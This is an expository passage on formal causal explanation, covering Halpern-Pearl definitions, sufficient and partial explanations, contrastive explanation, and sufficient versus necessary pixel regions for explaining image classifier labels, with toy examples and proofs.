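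Reducing surprise isn't enough to explain an outcome, however. A falling barometer makes rain less surprising without explaining it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case of Salmon's, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. If we knew what the pills do but not that men can't become pregnant, hearing about the pills would make the outcome less surprising, even though they had nothing to do with it.

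Woodward and Hitchcock proposed that an explanation should help us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which ask how the outcome would have changed under various interventions. On this account, a falling barometer does not explain the rain, since forcing its needle up would not stop the rain. The account does not specify which of these questions matter to a particular listener.

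### What the listener considers possible

Part II of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* combines Gärdenfors's attention to the listener with causal models. Suppose someone knows the equations of a model but not which context is the actual one, and let K be the set of contexts this person considers possible. Then X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- φ is true in every context in K, so the person already knows that it happened.
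- In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of φ, though it may include unnecessary parts.
- No smaller part of X = x meets the previous condition.
- X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the person does not yet know it.

In the forest example, one arsonist's match is not enough to start the fire, but two are. If nothing else could have started it, anyone who sees the fire can infer that both arsonists dropped a match. K then contains a single context, and there is nothing left to explain. If lightning might also have started the fire, the two matches together are an explanation. One match alone is not an explanation, because K may include a context in which only one arsonist dropped a match and lightning started the fire.

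Some events have no explanation under this definition. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube would cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons, which the model represents by an exogenous variable. If both may have happened at once, there are contexts in which the tube is faulty but is not a cause of the missing picture, so the faulty tube is not an explanation, and neither is anything else in the model. Adding an endogenous variable for the unknown reasons creates an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to explaining mysterious events by naming gods, or a cluster of symptoms by giving it a medical name.

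When the person is also unsure of the equations, K contains pairs of a model and a context. An explanation can then include both facts and causal information, such as the link between asbestos and lung cancer.

### A cause that guarantees the outcome

The Part II definition has no condition under which an explanation must be enough to bring about the outcome in other circumstances. Halpern added one in *Actual Causality*, and Chockler and Halpern use the result for image classifiers. It starts from the notion of a sufficient cause. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets these conditions:

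- **SC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **SC2.** Some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ in (M, u). The rest of that actual cause may lie outside X.
- **SC3.** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x] φ for every context u′.
- **SC4.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

SC3 requires that setting X to x makes φ true in every context. SC2 requires the explanation to be connected to an actual cause of φ, but deliberately does not require it to contain the whole cause. Suppose a candidate needs only one vote from three voters, A, B and C, and that A and C vote in favor. The actual cause of the victory is the pair of votes, but A's vote would have been enough in any context, so it should count as an explanation. SC2 permits this because A's vote is part of the pair. Chockler and Halpern contrast SC2 with a stricter condition that Mothilal and colleagues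 used in 2021, under which an explanation must contain a whole actual cause in every context. The only explanation would then be that all three voted in favor, since in one context all three did.

One might expect SC3 to make SC2 unnecessary, at least if φ can be false at all. Chockler and Halpern show that it doesn't, using a model with the equations

- A = B
- C = A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

in a context where all three variables are 1. Forcing A to 1 guarantees C = 1, so A = 1 passes SC3. But changing A to 0 leaves B at 1, and C is still 1. Changing both A and B to 0 does make C = 0, but so does changing B alone, because A then follows B. B = 1 is therefore a cause by itself, any larger set that contains it fails the minimality condition AC3, and A = 1 is not part of any cause. It guarantees the outcome without having helped to cause it, at least in this model. If ¬A ∧ B had a variable of its own, we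 could hold that variable at its actual value, 0, and A = 1 would become a cause, just as Suzy's throw does when we hold Billy's miss fixed.

Chockler and Halpern's main example of a sufficient cause involves three arsonists. They give three contexts, u₁ to u₃, and claim that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause of the fire in u₁ and u₂. The example needs a small correction, so the table adds a fourth context.

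| Context | Matches needed | Who drops one | Fire if we force match 1 | Fire if we force match 2 | Fire if we force both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| u₂ | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| u₃ | 2 | 1 and 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| u₄ (added) | 2 | nobody | no | no | yes |

With only the first three contexts, match 1 passes SC3 by itself. In u₃ it takes two matches, but arsonist 3 supplies the other one. Match 1 is also part of an actual cause in u₁ and u₂, so the pair is not minimal and the claim fails. In u₄ a single match is not enough, so once we include this context, neither match passes SC3 alone. The two together do, and the claim is correct. With or without u₄, the pair is not a sufficient cause in u₃, because arsonist 2 doesn't drop a match there and SC1 fails.

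### Explanation relative to K

SC3 covers every context the model allows, which is often more than anyone cares about. Halpern's later definition of explanation limits it to a chosen set. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to a set K of contexts if it meets these conditions:

- **EX1.** (a) In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ. (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ for every context u in K.
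- **EX2.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

Unlike in Part II, K can contain contexts in which φ is false, and these contexts make EX1(b) harder to satisfy. In the toy image, if K contains every way of masking the four regions, the explanations of "cat" are {T = 1} and {E = 1, W = 1}, so the ears no longer appear alongside the tail.

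Halpern uses a fire that lightning and a dropped match might start to show that actual causes and explanations can differ. When both sources are present, the actual causes are the same as with the two arsonists, and K contains all four combinations of lightning or none and a match or none. If either source is enough to start the fire, the pair is the actual cause, but each source by itself is an explanation. If the fire needs both, each source by itself is an actual cause, but only the pair is an explanation.

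The listener's knowledge still matters because it determines K. Suppose the fire needs both sources and the listener already knows that lightning struck. K then contains only the two contexts with lightning, and the match alone is an explanation. This explanation is trivial because anyone who knows about the lightning and sees the fire can infer the match. Halpern calls an explanation nontrivial if K contains a context where φ is true and X = x is false, but novelty of this kind is now an optional condition.

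### Partial explanations

Few explanations hold in every context, and people often accept one that holds in most. Given a probability for each context in K, X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) if

α ≤ Pr(some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ | X = x and φ are true)

β ≤ Pr([X ← x] φ)

provided that no smaller part of X = x reaches the same two values and that EX3 holds. The number α measures necessity. Among the cases where X = x and φ both occurred, it gives the share in which X = x helped to cause φ. The number β measures sufficiency, as the share of all contexts in K where forcing X to x produces φ. A full explanation has goodness (1, 1).

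An example that Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors shows how the two numbers work. Victoria is tanned. She may have taken a vacation in the Canary Islands, where it may have been sunny, and she may have gone to a tanning salon:

Tan = (Vacation ∧ Sun) ∨ Salon

Suppose K contains six contexts with the following probabilities.

| Vacation | Sun | Salon | Probability | Tanned? | Is the vacation part of a cause? | Tanned if we force the vacation? |
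|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no | – | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | no | – | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | – | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no | – | no |

Victoria took a vacation and is tanned in the first two contexts, which have a total probability of 0.4. The vacation helped to cause the tan only in the first, so the highest possible α is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Forcing the vacation produces a tan in four contexts, so the highest possible β is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The same calculation gives these results for the other candidates. The last column shows each candidate's probability given that Victoria is tanned.

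| Candidate | α | β | Probability given the tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sun | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vacation and sun | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Salon | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Someone satisfied with goodness (0.75, 0.8) can stop at "she went to the Canaries", and adding the sun would then violate minimality. Reaching (1, 1) requires mentioning both the vacation and the sun. The vacation is the most likely of the four candidates but has the lowest α. Halpern and Pearl note this tension between how probable an explanation is and how well it explains, but offer no rule for resolving it.

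Part II had one measure of goodness, corresponding to α. If K contained only the three contexts in which Victoria is tanned, as Part II requires, β would be 1 for every candidate in the table, because none of them can remove an existing tan. Sufficiency therefore means little unless K includes contexts where the outcome is absent. For rare outcomes, such as a tumor on a scan, both α and β depend heavily on which contexts K contains and how probable they are.

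The Suzy and Billy example shows why β isn't enough by itself. Let K contain the four combinations of Suzy throwing or not and Billy throwing or not, all equally likely. Either throw guarantees that the bottle shatters, so β = 1 for both. Suzy's throw is a cause whenever she throws, so it has goodness (1, 1), as Chockler and Halpern point out. Billy's throw is a cause only when Suzy doesn't throw, which is half of the contexts in which he throws, so it has α = 0.5.

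An explanation can score well and still be useless. Suppose the listener thinks it barely possible that the forest burned in some gas other than oxygen. The presence of oxygen then counts as unknown, and under Part II it is a very good partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore also define explanatory power, using the listener's probabilities from before the fire. It is roughly the probability that the fire occurs with X = x as a cause, given that X = x is true. This is high for a dropped match and very low for oxygen, since forests are full of oxygen and seldom burn. A falling barometer has no power to explain rain, because it never causes rain.

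### What the listener wants to do

All these measures describe the listener by a set of contexts and their probabilities. Harding and colleagues think this leaves out the listener's purpose. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either can cause fires. If both caused the fire, "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" rule out the same number of possibilities for him, but only the first helps him decide whether to replace his own roof. Under Part II, neither statement can be an explanation, because Bob already knows both are true.

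Being told a cause you already know can still be informative. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds Charlie cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If she answers "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday had nothing to do with it, because otherwise she would have mentioned it. Halpern's later definition can count her answer as an explanation, since it no longer requires an explanation to be new to the person asking, but it doesn't account for what Bob infers from her choice of words.

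Minimality is harder to defend. Two roommates each took some of Bob's milk, and either theft would have been enough to make him notice. By EX2, each theft alone is an explanation, but the two together are not. Bob wants to confront whoever is responsible, so an answer that includes both thefts is better for him. One could reply that he is asking who took the milk, which is a different question from why it is gone.

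Harding and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves the listener's expected results in the decisions he faces. Short explanations tend to score higher because long ones take more effort, and so do explanations that cite causes the listener doesn't already know, because these change more of his decisions. However, nobody can score an explanation without specifying those decisions or a general stand-in for them. Their stand-in is a game in which the listener picks one variable to intervene on and earns points for each context where this changes the outcome.

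### Why this rather than that?

A question can reveal what the listener wants to know. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than earning an honest living. The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This gives another reason to leave out oxygen when explaining why a barn burned down, even for a listener who knows nothing about oxygen. Barns that don't burn have oxygen too, so the explanation should cite something they lack, such as a lit cigarette dropped in the hay.

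Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, builds this condition into causal models. His example is a program that identifies arthropods by five features and returns "unknown" if they match no entry in its list. Three of the entries are:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |

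When the program returns "bee", each of the five features is an actual cause, because if any one of them were changed, the program would no longer return "bee". Suppose someone asks why the output was "bee" rather than "fly". Miller answers with a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X = x is part of an actual cause of "bee" and X = y would be part of a cause of "fly" in some hypothetical situation. The difference condition requires each variable in X to have different values in the two halves, and X must include as many variables as this allows. The answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. It omits the legs and eyes, although they are causes of "bee", because a fly has the same ones. If the question had been "why not a spider?", the answer would have included all five features.

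The difference condition selects among the causes, and the second half of the pair adds what would have had to be different. Miller proves that we get the same selection if we assume that the fact and the alternative are the only possible outcomes. If every animal must be a bee or a fly, we can't remove just the stinger, because the program would return "unknown". The stinger and the wings have to change together, and as a pair they form an ordinary actual cause. To turn contrastive causes into explanations, Miller adds a set K as in Part II, so that the answer can also leave out differences the listener already knows.

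Miller treats "why was this one a bee but that one a fly?" as a separate kind of question, because it compares two actual cases and needs no hypothetical one. He cites a study of intensive-care doctors, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar signs but possibly different diagnoses.

A contrastive answer is shorter partly because it does not provide the guarantee in EX1(b). A stinger and four wings are enough to distinguish a bee from a fly, but the classifier labels an animal with those features and eight legs "unknown". If K contains every combination of features, a full explanation of "bee" has to list all five features.

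## How is a classifier turned into a causal model?

In the toy example, the equation O = T ∨ (E ∧ W) describes the whole classifier. Nobody can write such a short equation for a real neural network. But to apply the definitions of cause and explanation, we only need to find the output for any setting of the inputs, which we can do by running the network. Chockler and colleagues therefore represent the entire network by a single equation and leave its inner workings unspecified.

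### One switch per pixel

They build a separate causal model for each combination of a classifier N and an image x:

1. Run the classifier on x and record the label N(x), for instance "cat".
2. Give every pixel a variable that works like a switch. The value 1 means that the pixel has its original color, and 0 means that a fixed substitute replaces it.
3. Add one output variable, O. To find its value, mask every pixel whose switch is at 0 and run the classifier on the result. If the label is still N(x), then O = 1. If it is anything else, O = 0.
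4. Let the exogenous variables set each switch directly.

The first layer of the model consists of the switches, and the second contains only O. If V stands for the full list of switches, the equation for O is

O = 1 if N(V ⊙ x) = N(x), and O = 0 otherwise

where V ⊙ x is the image x after masking. When the substitute is zero, ⊙ is ordinary multiplication, pixel by pixel.

A context determines only which pixels are visible. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ contexts, including the full image, u₁, where every switch is 1, and the blank image, u₀, where every switch is 0. The toy image has four switches, one per region, so it has 16 contexts. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a common input size, has 50,176 switches.

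O carries less information than the classifier's output. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network labels a picture "wash basin" but returns "toilet seat" once they mask the pixels that matter. In the model this is O = 0, the same as if the network had returned "school bus". O also leaves out the network's confidence. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, also use an output with only two values. They think this loses little, since a variable that is 1 if the bank accepts the loan and 0 if it doesn't is enough to answer "why was my loan accepted?"

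The same two layers work for inputs other than images, with each variable ranging over its feature's usual values. In an example from Biradar and colleagues, a program approves a loan if the applicant's credit score is over 700 and the account balance is over $3,000. It rejects an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. A balance over $3,000 would have reversed the decision, but changing only the score would not have, so the balance is the only but-for cause of the rejection.

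### Colors instead of switches

Chockler and Halpern use a model with the same two layers but different variables. Each pixel's variable records its color and intensity, and O is the label itself. Every combination of pixel values occurs in some context, so the contexts are all the possible images. The probability of a context is then the probability of encountering that image. They also assume that the network returns a single label and always gives the same image the same label.

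Intervening on a switch can only mask a visible pixel, whereas intervening on a color can change it to any other color. This difference affects which regions count as causes. Suppose covering a cat's head with gray leaves the label "cat", because the body is still visible, but painting a dog's head there changes the label to "dog". The cat's head passes AC2 in the color model, because AC2 requires only that some alternative values change the outcome, but it fails AC2 in the switch model with gray as the substitute.

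Sufficiency is harder to achieve in the color model than in the switch model. If the set K contains all images, a cat's head fully explains the label only if pasting it onto any image produces "cat". Chockler and Halpern note that a small head might produce this label only on the original image, while a large one would do so on more images. A smaller K brings the two models closer. They suggest a K made up of the original image and all its partial coverings, which are the contexts of the switch model.

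### Why contingencies drop out

In both models the pixels are causally independent, like the regions of the toy image. This is hard to dispute for switches, because when Chockler and colleagues pasted patches onto photographs, the pixels outside a patch kept their values. It is a stronger assumption for colors, and Chockler and Halpern call it nontrivial.

Because the pixels are independent, any that we hold at their actual values would have kept those values anyway, so AC2 again reduces to the but-for test on sets of pixels.

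This also depends on having no variables between the pixels and O. Suppose the toy classifier has a hidden unit H that responds to the ears and whiskers only when the tail is masked:

- H = E ∧ W ∧ ¬T
- O = T ∨ H

Every combination of regions gets the same label as before. H = 0 in the full image, so if the model includes H, we can hold it at 0 while masking the tail, and the label becomes "not cat". The tail is then an actual cause by itself, like Suzy's throw, and the ears and whiskers are no longer part of any cause. The two-layer model leaves H out, so it gives the same causes whether or not the network works this way, and someone with only black-box access could not tell whether it does.

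### When sufficiency implies necessity

Under Halpern's definition, a sufficient cause must guarantee the outcome in every context (SC3), and some part of it must belong to an actual cause (SC2). Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which we no longer need to check SC2. It makes five assumptions about a set of variables:

- **(a)** The variables are causally independent.
- **(b)** Every combination of their values occurs in some context.
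- **(c)** They include every variable on which the outcome directly depends.
- **(d)** Some setting of them makes the outcome false.
- **(e)** The candidate X is part of the set.

Under these assumptions, X = x is a sufficient cause exactly when it satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4. For an image classifier, the set consists of all the pixels. (a) is an assumption of the models, and (b), (c) and (e) hold by construction. (d) holds if at least one context has a different label.

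The proof starts from the actual image, in which X = x and the label is, say, "cat". By (d), some change to the pixels changes the label. We choose such a change whose set of changed pixels, Y, is minimal.

Y must contain at least one pixel of X. Otherwise, the altered image would still have X = x. By (b), some context gives the pixels exactly these altered values, and by (c) the label in that context is the same as for the altered image, so it is not "cat". This contradicts SC3, which requires the label to be "cat" in every context if X = x.

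Y is also an actual cause of "cat". Changing Y removes the label, and changing only part of Y would not, because Y is minimal and contingencies make no difference. X therefore shares a pixel with an actual cause, which satisfies SC2.

In the toy image, the tail guarantees "cat" in all 16 contexts and belongs to both actual causes of the label, {E, T} and {W, T}. In the earlier model with A = B and C = A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), A = 1 guarantees C = 1 without being part of a cause. The theorem does not apply to that model, which violates (a) because forcing B changes A, and (b) because A and B have the same value in every context.

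Chockler and Halpern add that we can then also drop condition EX1(a) from the definition of explanation. If K leaves out some contexts, we must also assume that the altered image in the proof belongs to K, because EX1(b) applies only to images in K.

Chockler and Halpern use an artificial classifier of black and white pixels to show that Theorem 1 has no counterpart for partial explanations. In a version with eleven pixels, the classifier returns "even" if an even number of the last ten are black, except that when none of the ten is black, it returns "even" only if the first pixel is black.

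Suppose that 90% of images have an even number of black pixels among the last ten, that all such arrangements are equally likely, and that the first pixel is independently black half the time. Forcing the first pixel to be black raises the probability of "even" from about 89.9% to 90%. The statement that the first pixel is black therefore reaches a sufficiency score of β = 0.9, which the empty set does not. But the statement is part of a cause only if the last ten pixels are all white. In any other image labeled "even", changing any one of the last ten pixels removes the label, and changing the first pixel has no effect on it. The statement's necessity score, α, is therefore only 1/512.

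### Starting from a blank image

For the switch model, Chockler and colleagues propose a definition that uses a single context, the blank image. A set of switches V_exp, or the corresponding region, is an explanation of the label N(x) if it meets two conditions:

- **EXIM1.** (M, u₀) ⊨ [V_exp ← 1](O = 1).
- **EXIM2.** V_exp is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies EXIM1.

A region of an image is a sufficient explanation if it meets two conditions. The first, EXIM1, is that revealing the region in an otherwise blank image brings back the original label.

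The toy image has two sufficient explanations, the regions {T} and {E, W} found earlier. The region {E, W} is minimal even though {T} is smaller, because EXIM2 compares a region only with its own parts.

If the blank image already has the original label, we can satisfy EXIM1 without revealing anything, and the only explanation is the empty set. The toy classifier would return "not cat" for a picture of a dog, as it does for a blank image, so the definition gives no informative explanation of that label. With a different substitute for the masked pixels, the blank image might get a different label.

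Chockler and colleagues considered requiring a region to produce the label whatever values the other pixels have. They rejected this for images because they find the results much less intuitive, and they cite the output of Anchors, an explanation tool with a similar aim. Using a single context instead gives a weaker guarantee. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient explanation for a photograph of a ladybug, but when they revealed a few more pixels of the same photograph (their paper gives both 10 and 20), the classifier changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

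### A cause of "not cat"

Chockler and colleagues show in Lemma A.2 that if the blank image and x have different labels, V_exp is an explanation of N(x) in this sense exactly when V_exp = 0 is an actual cause of O = 0 in (M, u₀). In the toy example, a region is a sufficient explanation of "cat" exactly when its being masked is an actual cause of "not cat" in the blank image.

The proof matches the conditions one by one. AC1 holds because in the blank image every switch is at 0 and the label is not the original one. A switch at 0 has only one other value, so changing the candidate cause means revealing the region. Since contingencies make no difference, AC2 then amounts to EXIM1. AC3 matches EXIM2 because both are minimality conditions.

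We can check this on the four regions. In the blank image, T = 0 is an actual cause of "not cat", because revealing the tail changes the label. Neither E = 0 nor W = 0 is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause. Revealing the grass never affects the label. The table compares these causes with those in the full image.

| | Blank image (u₀) | Full image (u₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | not cat | cat |
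| Intervention | reveal a region | mask a region |
| Actual causes | {T = 0} and {E = 0, W = 0} | {E = 1, T = 1} and {W = 1, T = 1} |

A sufficient explanation of "cat" is therefore not usually an actual cause of "cat" in the original image. It corresponds to a cause of a different outcome in an artificial image. Causes in the original image lead instead to necessary explanations, which are regions that change the label when masked.

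A sufficient explanation may not overlap with a cause in the full image. Suppose an image has three regions, R, S and Q, and the classifier returns "ladybug" only if R alone is visible, S and Q alone are visible, or all three are visible. {R} is then a sufficient explanation. In the full image, masking S alone or Q alone changes the label, so each is an actual cause. Masking R alone does not, and R cannot be part of a larger cause, because any larger set would include S or Q and so would not be minimal. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which applies only to regions that guarantee the label in every context. R does not guarantee it, since the label changes when only R and S are visible.

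### Sufficient responsibility

Some sufficient explanations are smaller than others, and Chockler and colleagues use this to score pixels. A pixel's degree of sufficient responsibility is

1 / (number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it)

or 0 if no explanation contains it. ReX ranks pixels by an approximation of this score. The next table applies the formula to the toy image, counting regions instead of pixels, and adds the classical degree of responsibility for "cat" in the full image.

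| Region | Smallest sufficient explanation containing it | Sufficient responsibility | Classical responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail (T) | {T} | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ears (E) | {E, W} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whiskers (W) | {E, W} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Grass (G) | none | 0 | 0 |

The tail has the highest sufficient responsibility because it produces the label on its own, although its classical responsibility is no higher than that of the ears or whiskers.

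Both columns use the same measure in different contexts. Halpern's later version of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. No variables need to be held fixed in the switch model, so k is the size of the cause. This gives classical responsibility in the full image and, by Lemma A.2, sufficient responsibility in the blank image.

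The choice of context can remove the distinction between close and unanimous votes that Chockler and Halpern originally wanted responsibility to capture. Each supporter of the winner has classical responsibility 1 after a 6–5 vote and 1/6 after an 11–0 vote. To calculate sufficient responsibility, we can start from an election in which all eleven voters oppose the candidate and restore actual votes until the candidate wins. This takes six votes in either case, so every supporter scores 1/6.

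*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. In the paper's example, a program approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score over 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who wants the money for education and has a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank qualifies in all three ways. The credit score and the bank balance get 1 each because either is an explanation alone. Age and purpose get 1/2 each because they form an explanation only together.

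The 2021 paper by Biradar and colleagues takes the classical approach, scoring each feature by the smallest but-for cause that contains it. To turn this applicant's approval into a rejection, we would have to change the credit score, the balance, and either the age or the purpose, so every feature scores 1/3. A high credit score alone would have been enough for approval, but lowering it alone would not have led to rejection. Sufficient responsibility captures only the first of these facts, and the classical score captures only the second.

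Biradar and colleagues prove that their formula is the only one with five properties they consider desirable. One is that when several features are merged into one, the merged feature's score cannot exceed the sum of their separate scores. In the toy image, the ears and whiskers each score 1/2, and merging them into a single region gives a score of 1, the sum of the two.

The division into regions can nevertheless reverse a ranking. Suppose the tail has 400 pixels, the ears and whiskers have 100 each, and the classifier needs every pixel of a region before it responds to that region. If each region has a single switch, the tail scores 1 and the ears score 1/2. If each pixel has its own switch, the smallest explanation containing a tail pixel has 400 pixels and the smallest containing an ear pixel has 200, so a tail pixel scores 1/400 and an ear pixel scores 1/200.

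## How do regions that suffice differ from regions the decision depends on?

A sufficient explanation can leave out most of the evidence for a label. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) studied a network that detects bleeding in brain scans in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. For each scan, they looked for a small sufficient region, which was enough to preserve the network's output, and a small necessary region, whose removal returned the output to its level for an average image. In the scans they show, the sufficient regions covered one or two hemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary regions contained at least part of every hemorrhage. One patient had bleeding in both frontal lobes, and the sufficient region covered only the left side. A doctor who saw only that region would not learn that the bleeding on the right also supported the network's output.

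### Necessary and complete explanations

In the switch model, Kelly and Chockler call a region V_exp a necessary explanation of the label if it satisfies the following condition and no smaller part of it does:

- **EXN1.** (M, u₁) ⊨ [V_exp ← 0](O = 0).

The context u₁ is the full image, so necessary explanations are the actual causes of the label in that image. For the toy classifier O = T ∨ (E ∧ W), the necessary explanations are {E, T} and {W, T}.

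A complete explanation is a region that yields the label when everything else is masked (EXIM1), changes the label when it alone is masked (EXN1), and has no smaller part that does both. In the toy image, {T} and {E, W} meet only the first condition, because masking either one leaves the other visible, and that still yields the label. {E, T} meets both, because it contains the tail and masking it leaves only the whiskers and grass. So does {W, T}, and the complete explanations here are therefore the same regions as the necessary ones.

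That is peculiar to this rule. If the classifier required both the ears and the whiskers, so that O = E ∧ W, masking either would remove the label. {E} and {W} would each be a necessary explanation, but {E, W} would be the only sufficient explanation and the only complete one. Sufficient regions tend to be small when any one of several pieces of evidence is enough for the label. When the label requires several pieces together, the necessary regions tend to be small instead.

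The election in which a candidate needs six of eleven votes shows the same pattern. Any six supporters are a sufficient explanation of the victory. A necessary explanation consists of one supporter if the vote was 6–5 and six if it was 11–0. A complete explanation consists of six supporters in both cases.

"Necessary" describes the region as a whole, not each pixel in it. {E, T} is a necessary explanation of "cat", yet masking only the ears or only the tail does not change the label. Necessary explanations are minimal, so if masking one pixel were enough to change the label, that pixel would be a necessary explanation by itself, and no larger region containing it would be. Masking any single pixel of a 500-pixel necessary explanation therefore leaves the label unchanged.

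"Necessary" also differs here from its usual meaning in logic, where x is necessary for y if y implies x, which makes y sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) contrasts this with the causal use, where y need not be sufficient for x. A label, for example, does not cause the pixels that produced it. In the toy example, the nearest logical condition is that the ears or the tail must be visible whenever the classifier returns "cat". {W, T} gives a similar condition, with the whiskers in place of the ears. But a necessary explanation yields such a condition only if revealing more of the image never removes the label.

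### Extra pixels that remove a label

A classifier with that property is monotonic. The toy classifier is monotonic because its equation contains no "not". Suppose we change the rule so that the ears and whiskers count only when the grass is masked:

O = T ∨ (E ∧ W ∧ ¬G)

The full image still gets the label "cat" because the tail is visible. Revealing either the tail or both the ears and whiskers in a blank image produces "cat", so the sufficient explanations are still {T} and {E, W}. But masking the tail in the full image now removes the label, because the ears and whiskers don't produce "cat" when the grass is visible. {T} is therefore the only necessary explanation and the only complete one.

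{E, W} and {T} have no regions in common. As long as the grass is visible, the label does not depend on the ears and whiskers. {E, W} meets the definition of a sufficient explanation, but it describes how the classifier treats a mostly blank image and is a poor guide to why this photograph received its label.

Real networks can behave like this. In one photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a region that was sufficient for the label "ladybug", but adding a few pixels to it changed the label to "eft". They cite the photograph as a case in which a sufficient and a necessary explanation need not overlap.

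Replacing the yes-or-no test with a probability does not remove the problem. We could fix some features at their actual values, draw the others at random, and measure how often the label stays the same. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that for a single decision this probability can fall as we fix more features. In the modified cat rule, for example, suppose each region we have not fixed is visible half the time. With the ears and whiskers fixed as visible, the classifier returns "cat" unless the tail is masked and the grass is visible, so the probability is 3/4. If we also fix the grass as visible, the classifier returns "cat" only when the tail is visible, and the probability falls to 1/2. Bassan and colleagues also prove that the average of this probability over all inputs never falls as we fix more features, but that average does not explain any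 particular decision.

### Regions that work in every context

One remedy is to ask more of a sufficient region. Given a set K of contexts, a region is a multi-context sufficient explanation if it satisfies this condition and no smaller part of it does:

- **EXMC1.** (M, u) ⊨ [V_exp ← 1](O = 1) for every context u in K.

If K contains only the blank image, this definition is the ordinary definition of a sufficient explanation. If K contains every possible masking, the region must produce the label no matter what else is visible. The original toy rule has the same explanations for both choices of K. Under the modified rule, with every masking in K, {E, W} doesn't produce the label when the grass is visible and the tail is masked, so {T} is the only explanation.

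If K includes the blank image, every multi-context explanation contains a single-context one. A region that produces the label in every context in K also produces it from the blank image, and we can then remove pixels until we reach a minimal region that still produces it from the blank image. Kelly and Chockler's Lemma 4.2 has the inclusion the wrong way round. It states that every multi-context explanation is part of some single-context one. In the printed proof, they argue that minimality is stricter for multi-context explanations, but these have to pass more tests, which can only require more pixels.

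A third rule confirms this:

O = E ∧ (W ∨ ¬G)

The classifier returns the label when the ears are visible and either the whiskers are visible or the grass is masked. In a blank image, revealing the ears is enough to get the label, and revealing any region without the ears is not, so the ears alone, {E}, are the only single-context explanation. They are not enough when the grass is visible and the whiskers are masked. The ears and whiskers together, {E, W}, are enough in every context, but {E} does not contain {E, W}.

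The table gives the explanations for all three rules, with K containing every masking.

| | T ∨ (E ∧ W) | T ∨ (E ∧ W ∧ ¬G) | E ∧ (W ∨ ¬G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient from blank | {T}, {E, W} | {T}, {E, W} | {E} |
| Sufficient in every context | {T}, {E, W} | {T} | {E, W} |
| Necessary | {E, T}, {W, T} | {T} | {E}, {W} |
| Complete | {E, T}, {W, T} | {T} | {E} |

The last column also shows that an explanation can pass both tests and still fail when more pixels are revealed. {E} is complete because revealing it on a blank image yields the label and masking it removes the label, but revealing the grass along with the ears loses the label again. A multi-context complete explanation must satisfy both EXMC1 and EXN1, and for this rule it is {E, W}.

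### When the two kinds of region must overlap

In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient explanation shares at least one pixel with every necessary explanation. To prove this, suppose a sufficient explanation S and a necessary explanation N had no pixel in common.

1. Reveal S in a blank image. The classifier returns the original label, because S is sufficient.
2. Reveal every other pixel outside N. The label stays the same, because the classifier is monotonic.
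3. The result is the original image with only N masked, so its label must differ from the original, because N is necessary.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so S and N must overlap.

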